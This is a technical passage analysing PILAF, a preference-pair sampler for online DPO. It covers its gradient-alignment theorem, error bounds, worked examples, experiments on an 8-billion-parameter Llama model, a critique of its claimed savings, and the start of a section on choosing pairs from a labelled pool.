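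$$w(x)\,\bar\mu(y_1,y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\bar Z}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)}.$$

An average over T-PILAF's pairs is therefore the same as an average over on-policy pairs in which each pair has a weight proportional to $1/\sigma'$. With this density, the general formula for the loss gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2\bar Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\theta)}{\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)}\;\nabla_\theta \Delta r_\theta\right].$$

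The sampler counts as fixed during each step, even though it depends on $\theta$.

To first order, the fraction equals $\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta$, and what remains is the formula for $\nabla_\theta J$ apart from a constant. Collecting the constants gives the theorem of Feng and colleagues:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla_\theta J + T_2,$$

where $T_2$ is an error of second order in the difference between true and implicit reward gaps. Apart from this error, lowering the DPO loss by a small gradient step moves the parameters in the direction of steepest ascent on $J$.

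The prompt weight matters when training uses many prompts. Without it, each prompt's contribution still points in the right direction, but prompts with a large $Z^+Z^-$ count too little in the sum, so the combined step can point in a different direction from $\nabla_\theta J$. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, leave the weight out and prove a version of the theorem for one prompt at a time. They interpret the missing factor as a different step size for each prompt.

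### How large the error is

Feng and colleagues bound $T_2$ by assuming that true and implicit rewards all lie between $-R$ and $R$. The fraction in the gradient then differs from $\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta$ by at most

$$0.1\,\big(1+e^{2R}\big)\,\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta\big)^2.$$

For $R = 1$ and a reward gap that is wrong by 0.5, this bound is 0.21, less than half of the error in the gap. For $R = 3$ it is about 10, which is too large to be useful. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, but it has a consistent direction. If the implicit gap is 3 and the true gap is 2.5, the fraction is $-0.63$ instead of $-0.5$. If the true gap is 3.5, it is 0.40 instead of 0.5. T-PILAF thus makes corrections too large when they narrow a wide implicit gap and too small when they widen it.

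The worst errors occur when the policy confidently ranks two responses in the wrong order. With an implicit gap of $-3$ and a true gap of 3, the fraction is 20 instead of 6. Such a pair would dominate the step, but the step would still move its implicit gap in the right direction.

Shi, Song and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing objectives instead of gradients. They show that a step on the DPO loss with this sampler is a step on $J$ plus an error term. They also bound the size of this error near the solution, relative to the remaining shortfall in $J$. The bound is about 0.32 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every estimated gap is within 0.5 of its true value. It rises to 14 if rewards range from 0 to 4 and the estimated gaps are only within 1. They warn that training can then converge poorly or diverge.

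To test the effect of reward size, they also trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using either online DPO or standard RLHF with a perfect reward model, and multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF's advantage over DPO grew as the rewards got larger, as the theory predicts. But larger rewards also make the labels more predictable and move the best policy further from the reference model, so the error term may not be the only cause.

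#### The start of training

When $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, every implicit reward is zero, so T-PILAF's tilts vanish and it produces ordinary on-policy pairs. These pairs need no correction here because the factor $\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)$ is ¼ for every pair, which only rescales the step, and the theorem gives $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta J$.

The linear approximation is also more accurate than usual here, because the sigmoid has no second-order term at zero. It overstates a pair's contribution by 2% when the true gap is 0.5 and by 8% when the true gap is 1. But when the true gap is 3, it gives 0.75, while the loss gradient contains 0.45.

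The correction matters only when implicit gaps are wide. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit gap of 1 requires a 22,000-fold change in odds, yet it lowers $\sigma'$ only from 0.25 to 0.20.

### Five samplers compared by angle

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how much the choice of pairs can change the direction of a step. One prompt has three possible responses, each with its own parameter, and $\beta = 1$. The current model gives each response a third of the time. The implicit rewards are 3, 0 and 0, so the reference model gives the first response 2.4% of the time. The true rewards are 3, 0.5 and 0, so the only error in the implicit rewards is that the second is 0.5 too low.

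The steepest way to raise $J$ is to raise the second parameter and lower the other two equally, in the proportions $(-1, 2, -1)$. The reward gap is wrong by the same amount in two comparisons, but the difference of sigmoids is 0.122 between the second and third responses and only 0.028 between the first and second. If both comparisons are equally common, as in on-policy sampling, the training step has the proportions $(-0.028, 0.151, -0.122)$ and lowers the third parameter more than four times as much as the first.

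T-PILAF pairs the first and second responses 5.5 times as often as the second and third. This changes the step to $(-0.157, 0.280, -0.122)$ in the same units. The ideal ratio is 4.3, which T-PILAF overshoots slightly because of its second-order error. Tilted pairs make up a share $p_0 = 0.83$ of its pairs here. Using only tilted pairs would raise the ratio to 10 and leave the step 13° from the correct direction.

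The table gives the angle between the average training step and $\nabla_\theta J$. It includes the simpler rule that PILAF uses in practice, which draws half the pairs from the current model and half from the tilted models. The third column is the cosine of the first angle, which is the fraction of the largest possible gain in $J$ that a small step of fixed length achieves.

| Source of pairs | Angle, first case | Share of greatest gain, first case | Angle, second case |
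|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 29° | 87% | 31° |
| One from each model | 24° | 91% | 9° |
| Both from the current model | 20° | 94% | 3.0° |
| PILAF, half tilted | 9° | 99% | 1.2° |
| T-PILAF | 4° | 99.7% | 2.1° |

In the first case, the samplers rank in the order one would hope for. But even with an angle of 20°, an on-policy step achieves 94% of the greatest possible gain. Better pairs can provide most of the remaining 6%, and no choice of pairs could add more than the full 6%.

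The second case leaves even less to gain, because on-policy sampling is only 3° off. The reference model gives all three responses equally often, the implicit rewards are 2, 0 and 0, and the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The current model therefore gives the first response 79% of the time. The second response is again undervalued, but now the comparison between the first and second responses dominates both $\nabla_\theta J$ and the on-policy average. Shrinking that comparison's contribution therefore mostly shortens the step and changes its direction little. The half-and-half rule does slightly better than T-PILAF here because it corrects less and so avoids some of the overshoot.

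These examples have three parameters and exact gradients. In a language model, a step sums over many prompts whose errors may cancel or add up, and nobody can calculate the angle from three responses. But the examples suggest that T-PILAF's advantage over on-policy sampling depends on the current model still producing a wide mix of responses whose implicit rewards differ by several units.

### A well-aimed average can still be noisy

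The theorem is about the average step. Real training uses a limited number of labels, each a 1 or a 0 instead of a win probability, so every step also contains noise.

In the first case above, T-PILAF uses 82% of its labels on comparisons with the first response, which wins them 92% to 95% of the time. It uses only 7% on the comparison between the second and third responses, where a label is most informative. On-policy sampling uses 22% of its labels on each of the three comparisons and the remaining third on pairs of identical responses.

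A step's error can be measured by dividing its typical sideways movement by its average movement along $\nabla_\theta J$. With 100 labels, this ratio is 0.98 for T-PILAF and 0.68 for on-policy sampling, so T-PILAF's step is less accurate even though its average direction is better. The ratios are equal at about 500 labels. With 10,000 labels, the ratio is 0.12 for T-PILAF and 0.36 for on-policy sampling, whose systematic error does not shrink with more labels.

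#### The statistical theorem

Feng and colleagues treat noise separately, by applying their general formula for the estimation error after $n$ labels to T-PILAF. At the optimal policy, the curvature of the true objective is

$$\nabla_\theta^2 J = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma_*, \qquad \Sigma_* = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta r^*(x,y)\big].$$

With T-PILAF, the covariance of the estimation error is provably at most a constant times $\Sigma_*^{-1}/n$. The estimate is therefore most precise in the directions where an error would lower $J$ most. The shortfall in $J$ is then on the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

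Feng and colleagues' bound contains the factor $(1 + \max_x Z^+Z^-)/(2\beta)$, although they write that this efficiency does not depend on details such as the reward function. The factor grows quickly as implicit rewards spread out. For normally distributed implicit rewards, $1 + Z^+Z^-$ is 3.7 at a standard deviation of 1 and 56 at a standard deviation of 2.

The proof also has a gap when the current model is far from optimal. It derives a covariance over the current model's responses, but the last line replaces them with the optimal policy's. The two are the same if $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Otherwise, the step needs a coverage coefficient like that of Kim and colleagues. T-PILAF only reweights the pairs that the current model can produce, so it does not solve the coverage problem.

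In the three-response example, suppose the model has already reached the optimal policy of the first case, and we estimate the rewards by a complete fit to new labels. For the same expected shortfall in $J$, T-PILAF needs about 15% fewer labels than on-policy sampling. Pairs from the reference model need eight times as many labels as T-PILAF, because the reference model rarely gives the first response. T-PILAF can thus be noisier in a single gradient step and still be more efficient in a complete fit, where efficiency also depends on the curvature of the loss. In this example, moving from reference-model pairs to on-policy pairs saves far more labels than adding the tilts.

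### The steepest direction is not always the fastest

Steepest ascent gives the greatest gain for a very short step, but another direction may be better for longer steps. In the second case above, adding 1 to the second parameter makes all the implicit reward gaps correct, so a single step reaches the optimal policy. This step points 24° away from $\nabla_\theta J$, while the best step along $\nabla_\theta J$ removes only about 87% of the shortfall.

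The difference arises because $\nabla_\theta J$ gives more weight to common responses. It lowers the parameter of the first response seven times as much as that of the third, although the implicit gap between them was already right. T-PILAF has the same weighting and points 26° away from the one-step solution. The policy-guided sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du, which starts from uniform pairs, points 17° away from $\nabla_\theta J$ but only 7° away from the solution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise attributes the faster convergence of their samplers to mixing in uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is useless for a language model, so this does not make their sampler preferable in practice, but it does show that a smaller angle to $\nabla_\theta J$ does not guarantee faster training.

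The direction of steepest ascent also depends on the optimiser. Feng and colleagues trained their models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's usual gradient size. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component. In the first case, all five samplers lower the first and third parameters and raise the second, so with exact gradients Adam's first step would be the same for all of them. Later steps would differ between samplers, but the angles in the table would not apply to them directly.

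#### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The error $T_2$ disappears as the implicit reward gaps approach the true ones. If the policy class is too limited to match the true gaps, some error remains however long training lasts. At the best policy in the class, $\nabla_\theta J$ is zero but the loss gradient may not be, in which case DPO moves to a worse policy. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that PILAF cannot always prevent this. They construct a problem in which online DPO with the PILAF sampler ends no better than offline DPO, while RLHF with an accurate reward model finds the best policy in the class.

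The one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues, in which raising one response always lowers the best one, illustrates the effect. The true objective is highest at $\beta\theta \approx -0.53$, but DPO stops at about $-0.45$ with either on-policy pairs or T-PILAF. This loses only about 2% of the available gain in $J$, so the error can be small. Both samplers also avoid the much worse outcome that a badly unbalanced dataset can cause.

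If preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, there may be no true reward with which to define $J$, and so no true objective for the training gradient to match. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO still has exactly one solution for any fixed sampling distribution that gives every response nonzero probability. But T-PILAF's sampling distribution changes whenever the policy does, and the solution changes with it.

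### Extension to PPO

The same idea can guide the collection of labels for a separate reward model. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues outline how to add it to the pipeline of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot predecessor. This is the standard pipeline with a separate reward model $r_\theta$ and a policy $\pi_\phi$ trained by PPO, and developers can repeat both stages with new labels. T-PILAF would choose the new pairs, using

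$$\pi_\phi^{\pm}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\,e^{\pm r_\theta(x,y)},$$

where $r_\theta$ now comes directly from the reward model.

The analysis also holds if PPO finds the exact optimum for the current reward model. Then $\pi_\phi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, so the policy depends on the reward model's parameters just as it does in DPO. Apart from a second-order error, a gradient step on the reward model's loss is therefore a step of steepest ascent, in the reward model's parameters rather than the language model's, on the value of $J$ that the retrained policy will reach.

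Real PPO runs stop before the exact optimum, which weakens the argument. Sampling from the tilted models also becomes harder, because a reward model normally scores complete responses and can't guide the choice of the next token. Feng and colleagues therefore propose mixing the outputs of $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ token by token, as in the DPO version. This mixture estimates the reward from how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, without using the reward model, so the estimate is too small if PPO stops early. Suppose the reward model has a gap of 3 between two responses, but PPO has changed their log-odds only half as much as the optimum requires. The sampler then uses a gap of 1.5 and gives the pair a weight of about 6.7 instead of 22.

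Results on two-stage training suggest that the extension is worth testing. Shi, Song and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset lacks information about which responses the current policy gives. They show that online DPO can outperform RLHF for this reason when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent its target and both have the same limitations. Collecting pairs with the current policy would give the reward model the missing information.

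A separate reward model may also need fewer labels than DPO. In a two-token task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token, Shi, Song and colleagues prove that the squared error of a suitable reward model falls as $k \log d/n$, whereas DPO's cannot fall faster than $d/n$. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these rates differ by a factor of about 14. Achieving the faster rate requires a search over which features matter, which usually takes too much computation, and a practical estimator is guaranteed only a slower rate. Feng and colleagues report experiments only with DPO, so it is unknown how much PILAF would improve a pipeline with PPO.

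## PILAF as an algorithm, and what its experiments show

The bound on T-PILAF's estimation error comes from how noise in the labels affects the fitted parameters. After proving this bound, Feng and colleagues simplify the sampler so that a language model can run it, and test the simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### The statistical argument

The information matrix $\Sigma$ is the average over pairs of the label variance times $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses. With a prompt weight $w(x)$ included in the average, this matrix is the curvature of the DPO loss at the true parameters $\theta^*$. It also limits the noise, because the covariance of the gradient from a single label is at most $w_{\max}\Sigma$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest prompt weight. Near $\theta^*$, the error in the fitted parameters is the average noise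 multiplied by the inverse of the curvature. Its covariance after $n$ labels is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(w_{\max}\Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{w_{\max}}{n}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

T-PILAF, the exact scheme, uses each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)$, and the variance of the pair's label is $\sigma'(\Delta r^*)$. If the implicit gaps are accurate, these factors cancel, leaving the average of $gg^\top$ over pairs from the current model. At the optimal policy, this average is proportional to the curvature of the true objective $J$.

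If an error in one direction of parameter space lowers $J$ 100 times as much as an equally large error in another, T-PILAF estimates the first direction with a tenth of the standard error, so both errors lower $J$ by the same amount. The error in each of the $d$ directions lowers $J$ by an amount on the order of $1/n$, so the total shortfall is on the order of $d/n$. Feng and colleagues also bound the chance of an unusually large shortfall. With 100 parameters and enough labels, the shortfall has less than a 1% chance of exceeding its bound by half.

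The paper's title calls this sampling "optimal", but the theorem gives only an upper bound, which does not rule out a better sampler. In the three-response example from the previous section, the best mixture of pairs needs about 28% fewer labels than T-PILAF for the same shortfall once the model has reached the optimal policy of the first case. T-PILAF uses 15% of its labels on pairs of identical responses and 36% on the pair with the widest gap, whose outcome is easiest to predict. The best mixture uses none on identical responses and about 10% on the pair with the widest gap.

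The $d/n$ bound also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can express the true reward, and that training finds parameters close to $\theta^*$. Rewards and their first two derivatives must be bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. The curvature of $J$ must be nonzero in every direction, which is false for a standard language model because rescaling some of its weights together changes no output.

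Another condition limits how wrong the current model may be. The label variance it predicts for a pair must be at most a constant times the true variance, and this constant multiplies the bound. If the model assigns two responses equal rewards but their true rewards differ by 6, the constant must be at least 100.

Finally, the result applies in the limit of many labels for a fixed number of parameters. The experiments used 8 billion parameters and 161,000 prompts, so with one label per prompt, the ratio of parameters to labels, $d/n$, is about 50,000, and a bound of that size gives no guarantee. The argument could still be useful if only a few directions in parameter space matter for the task, but Feng and colleagues do not estimate how many do.

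### From T-PILAF to PILAF

PILAF replaces T-PILAF's variable share of tilted pairs with a coin toss. For each prompt, the current model writes both responses with probability ½. Otherwise, the sampler draws one response from each of two mixtures of logits:

$$\ell^{+} = (1+\beta)\,\ell_\theta - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \ell^{-} = (1-\beta)\,\ell_\theta + \beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}}.$$

A labeller picks the better response, and training continues with the ordinary DPO loss. The coefficient is the same $\beta$ that sets the KL penalty, so the method adds no setting to tune.

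This procedure makes two approximations. Like the sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du, it tilts each token separately instead of the whole response. It also replaces the normalising factors $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ with 1, which fixes the share of tilted pairs at one half and makes all the prompt weights equal.

#### Are the normalising factors close to 1?

Feng and colleagues justify the second approximation by arguing that $e^{r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 when $\beta$ is small. But $r_\theta$ is $\beta$ times a log-ratio that training can make large. If training succeeds, $r_\theta$ approaches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, so its range does not shrink with $\beta$.

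The paper's results give a lower bound on $Z^+$. The average implicit reward of the current model's responses equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. In the iterative experiment, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the final policies had KL divergences of about 23 to 35, so the average implicit reward was about 2.3 to 3.5. At a KL divergence of 25, $Z^+$ must be at least $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

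The approximation is better than this suggests, because the share of tilted pairs depends only on the product $Z^+Z^-$. A high average implicit reward raises one factor and lowers the other by the same proportion, so only the spread of the implicit rewards affects the product. The reference model's probabilities must sum to one, and this ties the spread to the KL divergence. If the implicit rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, their variance is

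$$s^2 = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

At a KL divergence of 25, the standard deviation is 0.71. The factors are then about 16 and 0.11, but their product is only 1.65, and the exact scheme would use tilted pairs 62% of the time. At a KL divergence of 35, that share rises to 67%. Using tilted pairs half the time is therefore a tolerable approximation on a typical prompt, but a worse one on prompts where the model has moved much further. At a KL divergence of 100, the exact share is 88%, and T-PILAF would give the prompt about three times the weight of a prompt at 25.

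These figures also suggest that the theoretical correction was small in the experiments. A standard deviation of 0.71 means that the implicit gap between two random responses is typically about 1. The ratio of pairs with that gap to pairs with no gap is only 27% higher under T-PILAF than under on-policy sampling.

#### Decoding settings

Ordinary decoding settings also changed the distributions in the experiments. In the iterative test, the sampler divided all logits by a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. The temperature can matter more than the tilt. In the earlier example, T-PILAF's tilts change the chance that an answer begins with "Six" from 60% to 64% with one tilt and 56% with the other. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance is already 64% without a tilt, and the same two tilts change it to 70% and 58%.

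All runs also used top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$. At each step, this keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability, so responses that depend on a rarer token never appear. The theorems, however, assume pairs sampled from the full distributions.

#### Cost

An on-policy pair takes two generations, and a tilted pair takes the equivalent of four because both models must process every token of both responses. Half of PILAF's pairs are tilted, so it averages three generations per pair. For one pair on each of the 161,000 prompts, PILAF needs about 483,000 generations, compared with 322,000 for on-policy sampling and 1.29 million for choosing the best and worst of eight responses.

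PILAF uses the same number of labels but requires more generation, so with a cheap automatic labeller it has to save enough training to offset the extra generation.

### The main experiments

Feng and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Skywork's reward model, itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, both labelled the pairs and scored the policies on 8,550 test prompts.

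In the iterative test, the current model generated one pair for every training prompt, the reward model labelled them all, and DPO then made two passes over the data. All runs started from the same model, which had been trained in a first round with on-policy pairs. In the online test, each training step used newly generated and labelled pairs.

The experiments compared PILAF with three other sampling methods. "Vanilla" sampling drew both responses from the current model. (Shi, Zhou and Du use the same word for drawing both from the reference model.) Hybrid sampling drew one response from the current model and one from the reference model, and used XPO's modified loss. Best-of-eight sampling generated eight responses and sent the labeller only the two with the highest and lowest implicit reward.

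| Sampler | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: $J$ | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid (XPO) | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the highest reward and the highest $J$ in both tests. The reported $J$ of −8.96 for the online hybrid run is an error, since the run's reward and KL divergence give −8.07, but hybrid sampling comes last with either value.

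Most of PILAF's lead over vanilla sampling comes from staying closer to the reference model. In the iterative test, $J$ is higher by 1.38, of which 1.02 comes from the smaller KL penalty and 0.36 from higher reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 0.36 corresponds to a 59% win rate. In the online test, $J$ is higher by 0.69, but reward is higher by only 0.08, which corresponds to a 52% win rate. If the reward model reflects a reader's taste, that reader might hardly notice a difference between the online policies' answers.

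A lower KL divergence is still an advantage, because KL divergence is part of the true objective and a lower value usually means that the policy has kept more of the reference model's behaviour. Developers could also lower it by stopping earlier or raising $\beta$, so Feng and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence throughout training. On these plots, PILAF reaches a higher reward than vanilla sampling at a similar KL divergence. In the online test, however, it follows nearly the same curve as the best-of-eight sampler but gets further along it in the same number of steps.

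The choice of sampler also seems to matter less than how often new pairs are generated. The lowest $J$ in the online test is more than 3 points above the highest in the iterative test, while the samplers within the iterative test differ by at most 1.4 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the online test also used a higher temperature.

### The claimed 40% saving

Feng and colleagues report that PILAF reduces the annotation and computing required by more than 40% in the iterative test. They base this on the training curves, where PILAF reaches the other samplers' final rewards around halfway through the round, with about 40% less training time.

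Stopping training early saves training steps but no labels, because the reward model labelled every pair before training began. Training made two passes over the data, so a run that stops after 60% of its steps has already used every pair once and a fifth of them twice. Measuring a saving in labels would require training on smaller labelled sets to find how many pairs PILAF needs to match vanilla sampling.

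How much computation PILAF saves also depends on how long generation takes. Suppose generating the pairs and training on them each take 10 hours with vanilla sampling. If generation time is proportional to the number of model passes, PILAF needs 15 hours for generation and 6 for training, a total of 21 hours instead of 20. PILAF saves time overall only if vanilla generation takes less than 80% as long as training.

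PILAF saves no training in the first round because it starts with ordinary on-policy pairs. If two rounds are equally long, cutting the second round's training by 40% cuts the total by 20%. The overall percentage saved could rise with more rounds, but the iterative comparison covers only the second round.

The online test gives better evidence about label savings, because every step uses new labels. PILAF and vanilla sampling reached almost the same reward after the same number of steps, so the final scores suggest that PILAF saves few labels if only reward matters. PILAF probably needs fewer labels to reach a given value of $J$, though Feng and colleagues do not give a percentage for this test.

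### Starting from an overfitted model

In a third test, Feng and colleagues ran online DPO again, starting from a model they had deliberately overfitted to a fixed dataset of off-policy responses. A sampler that depends on the current model might work poorly here, because the model has learned peculiarities of the dataset.

| Sampler | Reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
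| Best of eight | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| Hybrid (XPO) | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

PILAF's lead over vanilla sampling grew from 0.69 to 1.74. With vanilla sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while the reward improved less and less. With PILAF, the divergence fluctuated at first but ended much lower. Feng and colleagues suggest that mixing in the reference model helps training leave a poor region of parameter space.

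The result fits the theory in one respect, because an overfitted model is likely to have wide implicit gaps, and on-policy training steps deviate most from the direction that raises $J$ fastest when the gaps are wide. But the overfitted model may not have been as bad a starting point as its name implies. All four samplers reached a higher reward from it than in the ordinary online test, and PILAF also reached a slightly higher $J$.

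The smaller KL divergence may have a simpler explanation than gradient alignment. A tilted pair compares a response that exaggerates what training has changed with one closer to the reference model. If the change did not improve the responses, the labels will not favour the exaggerated version, and training will tend to undo the change. Hybrid sampling, which compares the current model with the reference model, should have a similar effect, and it had the lowest KL divergence in two of the three tests. This is only weak support, because its loss was also different.

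### How much the results prove

Feng and colleagues report one result per method and test, without repeated runs or error bars, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged their experiment on Reddit summaries over five runs. Differences as small as the 0.08 in online reward could easily come from the random order of the data or the random choice of responses. The overall ranking is harder to attribute to luck, because if all four samplers were equally good and the runs independent, PILAF would come first in all three tests only one time in 64.

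The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, as in the experiments of Shi, Zhou and Du, so some of the gains may come from exploiting its errors. This problem probably affects PILAF less than vanilla sampling, because exploitation usually gets worse as a policy moves further from the reference model.

The experiments used no human labellers. People may respond differently to tilted pairs, especially if the exaggerated responses have an odd style that the reward model scores highly.

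The best-of-eight baseline was weaker than the version developers normally use, because it selected pairs by implicit reward instead of with a reward model. This restriction is fair if a paid person makes each judgement. But the comparison provides little evidence about projects that already have a cheap way to score responses, where the usual version might beat PILAF.

The restricted version is also more like PILAF than you might expect from its name. If implicit rewards are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 25, the highest and lowest rewards among eight responses differ by about 2.0 on average, while those of the two responses in a tilted pair differ by about 1.0. The best-of-eight sampler could therefore be similar to PILAF but too strong, and applied to every prompt instead of half of them. A test with two, three or four candidates might have shown whether a milder version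 would match PILAF.

Two more missing comparisons would help explain the gains. Feng and colleagues did not test the sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du, saying that it has more settings to tune. The two methods differ mainly in how far they tilt the models and how often, so this comparison would have shown whether the coefficient $\beta$ from the theory works better than ½. Feng and colleagues also did not vary the share of tilted pairs.

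The PILAF paper also does not measure gradient alignment in the language model. Because a simulated labeller's true reward is known, one could estimate the training gradient and $\nabla_\theta J$ from a large sample of responses, then check whether the two are closer under PILAF than under on-policy sampling. Without this check, a better final score is only indirect evidence for the theorem, particularly as the correction was probably small at these KL divergences.

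#### Tests by other researchers

Later papers cite PILAF, including *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), but no one seems to have independently replicated its experiments. The closest outside examination is by Shi, Song and colleagues, whose work includes a proof that the exact sampler can fail when the policy cannot represent the best responses.

To imitate such a policy, they froze the first half of the layers in a small GPT-2 model. Standard RLHF with a perfect reward model then did better than online DPO. This result agrees with their proof, but the experiment compares training methods, not samplers.

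A more informative replication could use the set-up of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label in online DPO. That study also uses HH-RLHF, but with only 10,000 pairs per setting, several random seeds, and labels from three open reward models and language models from the GPT-5 family. The case for using PILAF would be much stronger if it still outperformed on-policy sampling with different labellers and seeds, and under a judge that had not labelled the training pairs.

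## Selecting pairs to label from a large pool

PILAF changes how the model generates the responses in a pair. Another approach keeps the usual generation method but produces many more responses than anyone will label, then shows labellers only the pairs likely to be most informative. Eight responses to one prompt form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs, so 1,000 prompts give 28,000 pairs. A project that can afford only 1,000 labels has to choose among them.

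Selecting pairs from a large pool aims to find the labels that most reduce uncertainty about the best policy. Pairing the best and worst of eight responses also starts from a pool, but it needs a scorer and aims for a wide gap in quality.

### A design chosen before the first label

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the pool as a graph. Each response is a point, and an edge $e$ joins each pair of responses to the same prompt. A design $D$ assigns each edge a probability. Developers draw $n$ edges from $D$, labellers compare the two responses each edge joins, and DPO trains the policy on the results. The goal is to find the $D$ that maximizes the trained policy's expected $J$.

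Two matrices determine the answer:

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g_e\, g_e^\top\big], \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

As before, $g_e$ is the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards. $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the labels give about each direction of parameter space. It is the information matrix from the PILAF analysis, with the label variance left out. $I(\theta)$, the Fisher information of the policy, measures how much a change in each direction alters the policy's output.

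Han and colleagues prove that, for large enough $n$, the shortfall in $J$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

up to constant factors above and below. The dagger marks an inverse that ignores directions no comparison can reveal, such as adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt.

The proof starts from an exact identity. Substituting the closed form of $\pi^*$ into the true objective gives

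$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

For a small error $\delta$ in the parameters, the right side is about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\delta^\top I(\theta^*)\,\delta$. With $n$ labels, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ under DPO is at most a constant times $\Sigma_D^\dagger/n$, and combining this bound with the approximation gives the trace. For the lower bound, Han and colleagues use the van Trees inequality, which limits how precisely any method can estimate parameters from noisy data when the parameters follow a known distribution. With the same pairs, a different training method could therefore improve on DPO by at most a constant factor.

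The constant factors can be enormous. With eight responses, one parameter per response and logits between −3 and 3, one factor in the upper bound is about 80 million. The theorem gives a quantity to minimise, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a project needs, and it doesn't guarantee that a design whose trace is a third lower will do better. The trace is a more reliable guide when rewards are close together and labels are plentiful, because every label then has nearly the same variance and the quadratic approximation is accurate.

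Developers can't compute the trace at $\theta^*$ because they have no labels yet. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters $\theta_0$ instead. They prove that the resulting plug-in design has a trace within a constant factor of the lowest possible, where the constant depends on the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. Leaving out the label variance makes little difference at this stage, because the implicit rewards are all zero and the predicted variance is therefore the same for every pair.

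### A design for four answers

Suppose the pool for the egg question contains four answers. The reference model gives the first two 48% of the time each and the other two 2% each. With one parameter per answer, the trace is

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\sum_{i<j} \pi_i\,\pi_j\,V_{ij},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is proportional to the variance with which the labels determine the reward difference between answers $i$ and $j$. The design should therefore be most precise about answers that the policy often gives.

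The variance $V_{ij}$ follows the rules for electrical resistance. A comparison that receives a share $w$ of the labels acts like a wire of resistance $1/w$. If half of the labels compare answer $i$ with a third answer and the other half compare answer $j$ with that same third answer, the two resistances add in series and $V_{ij} = 2 + 2 = 4$. When several chains of comparisons connect two answers, they act like wires in parallel, so the variance is lower than any one of the chains would give alone.

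The table compares three designs. The second design, which Han and colleagues use as a baseline, draws two different answers one after the other in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. The last column leaves out the factor $1/\beta^2$.

| Design | Share on the two common answers | Share on common with rare (four pairs) | Share on the two rare answers | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0.81 |
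| In proportion to the reference model | 89% | 11% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Lowest trace | 58% | 38% | 4% | 0.53 |

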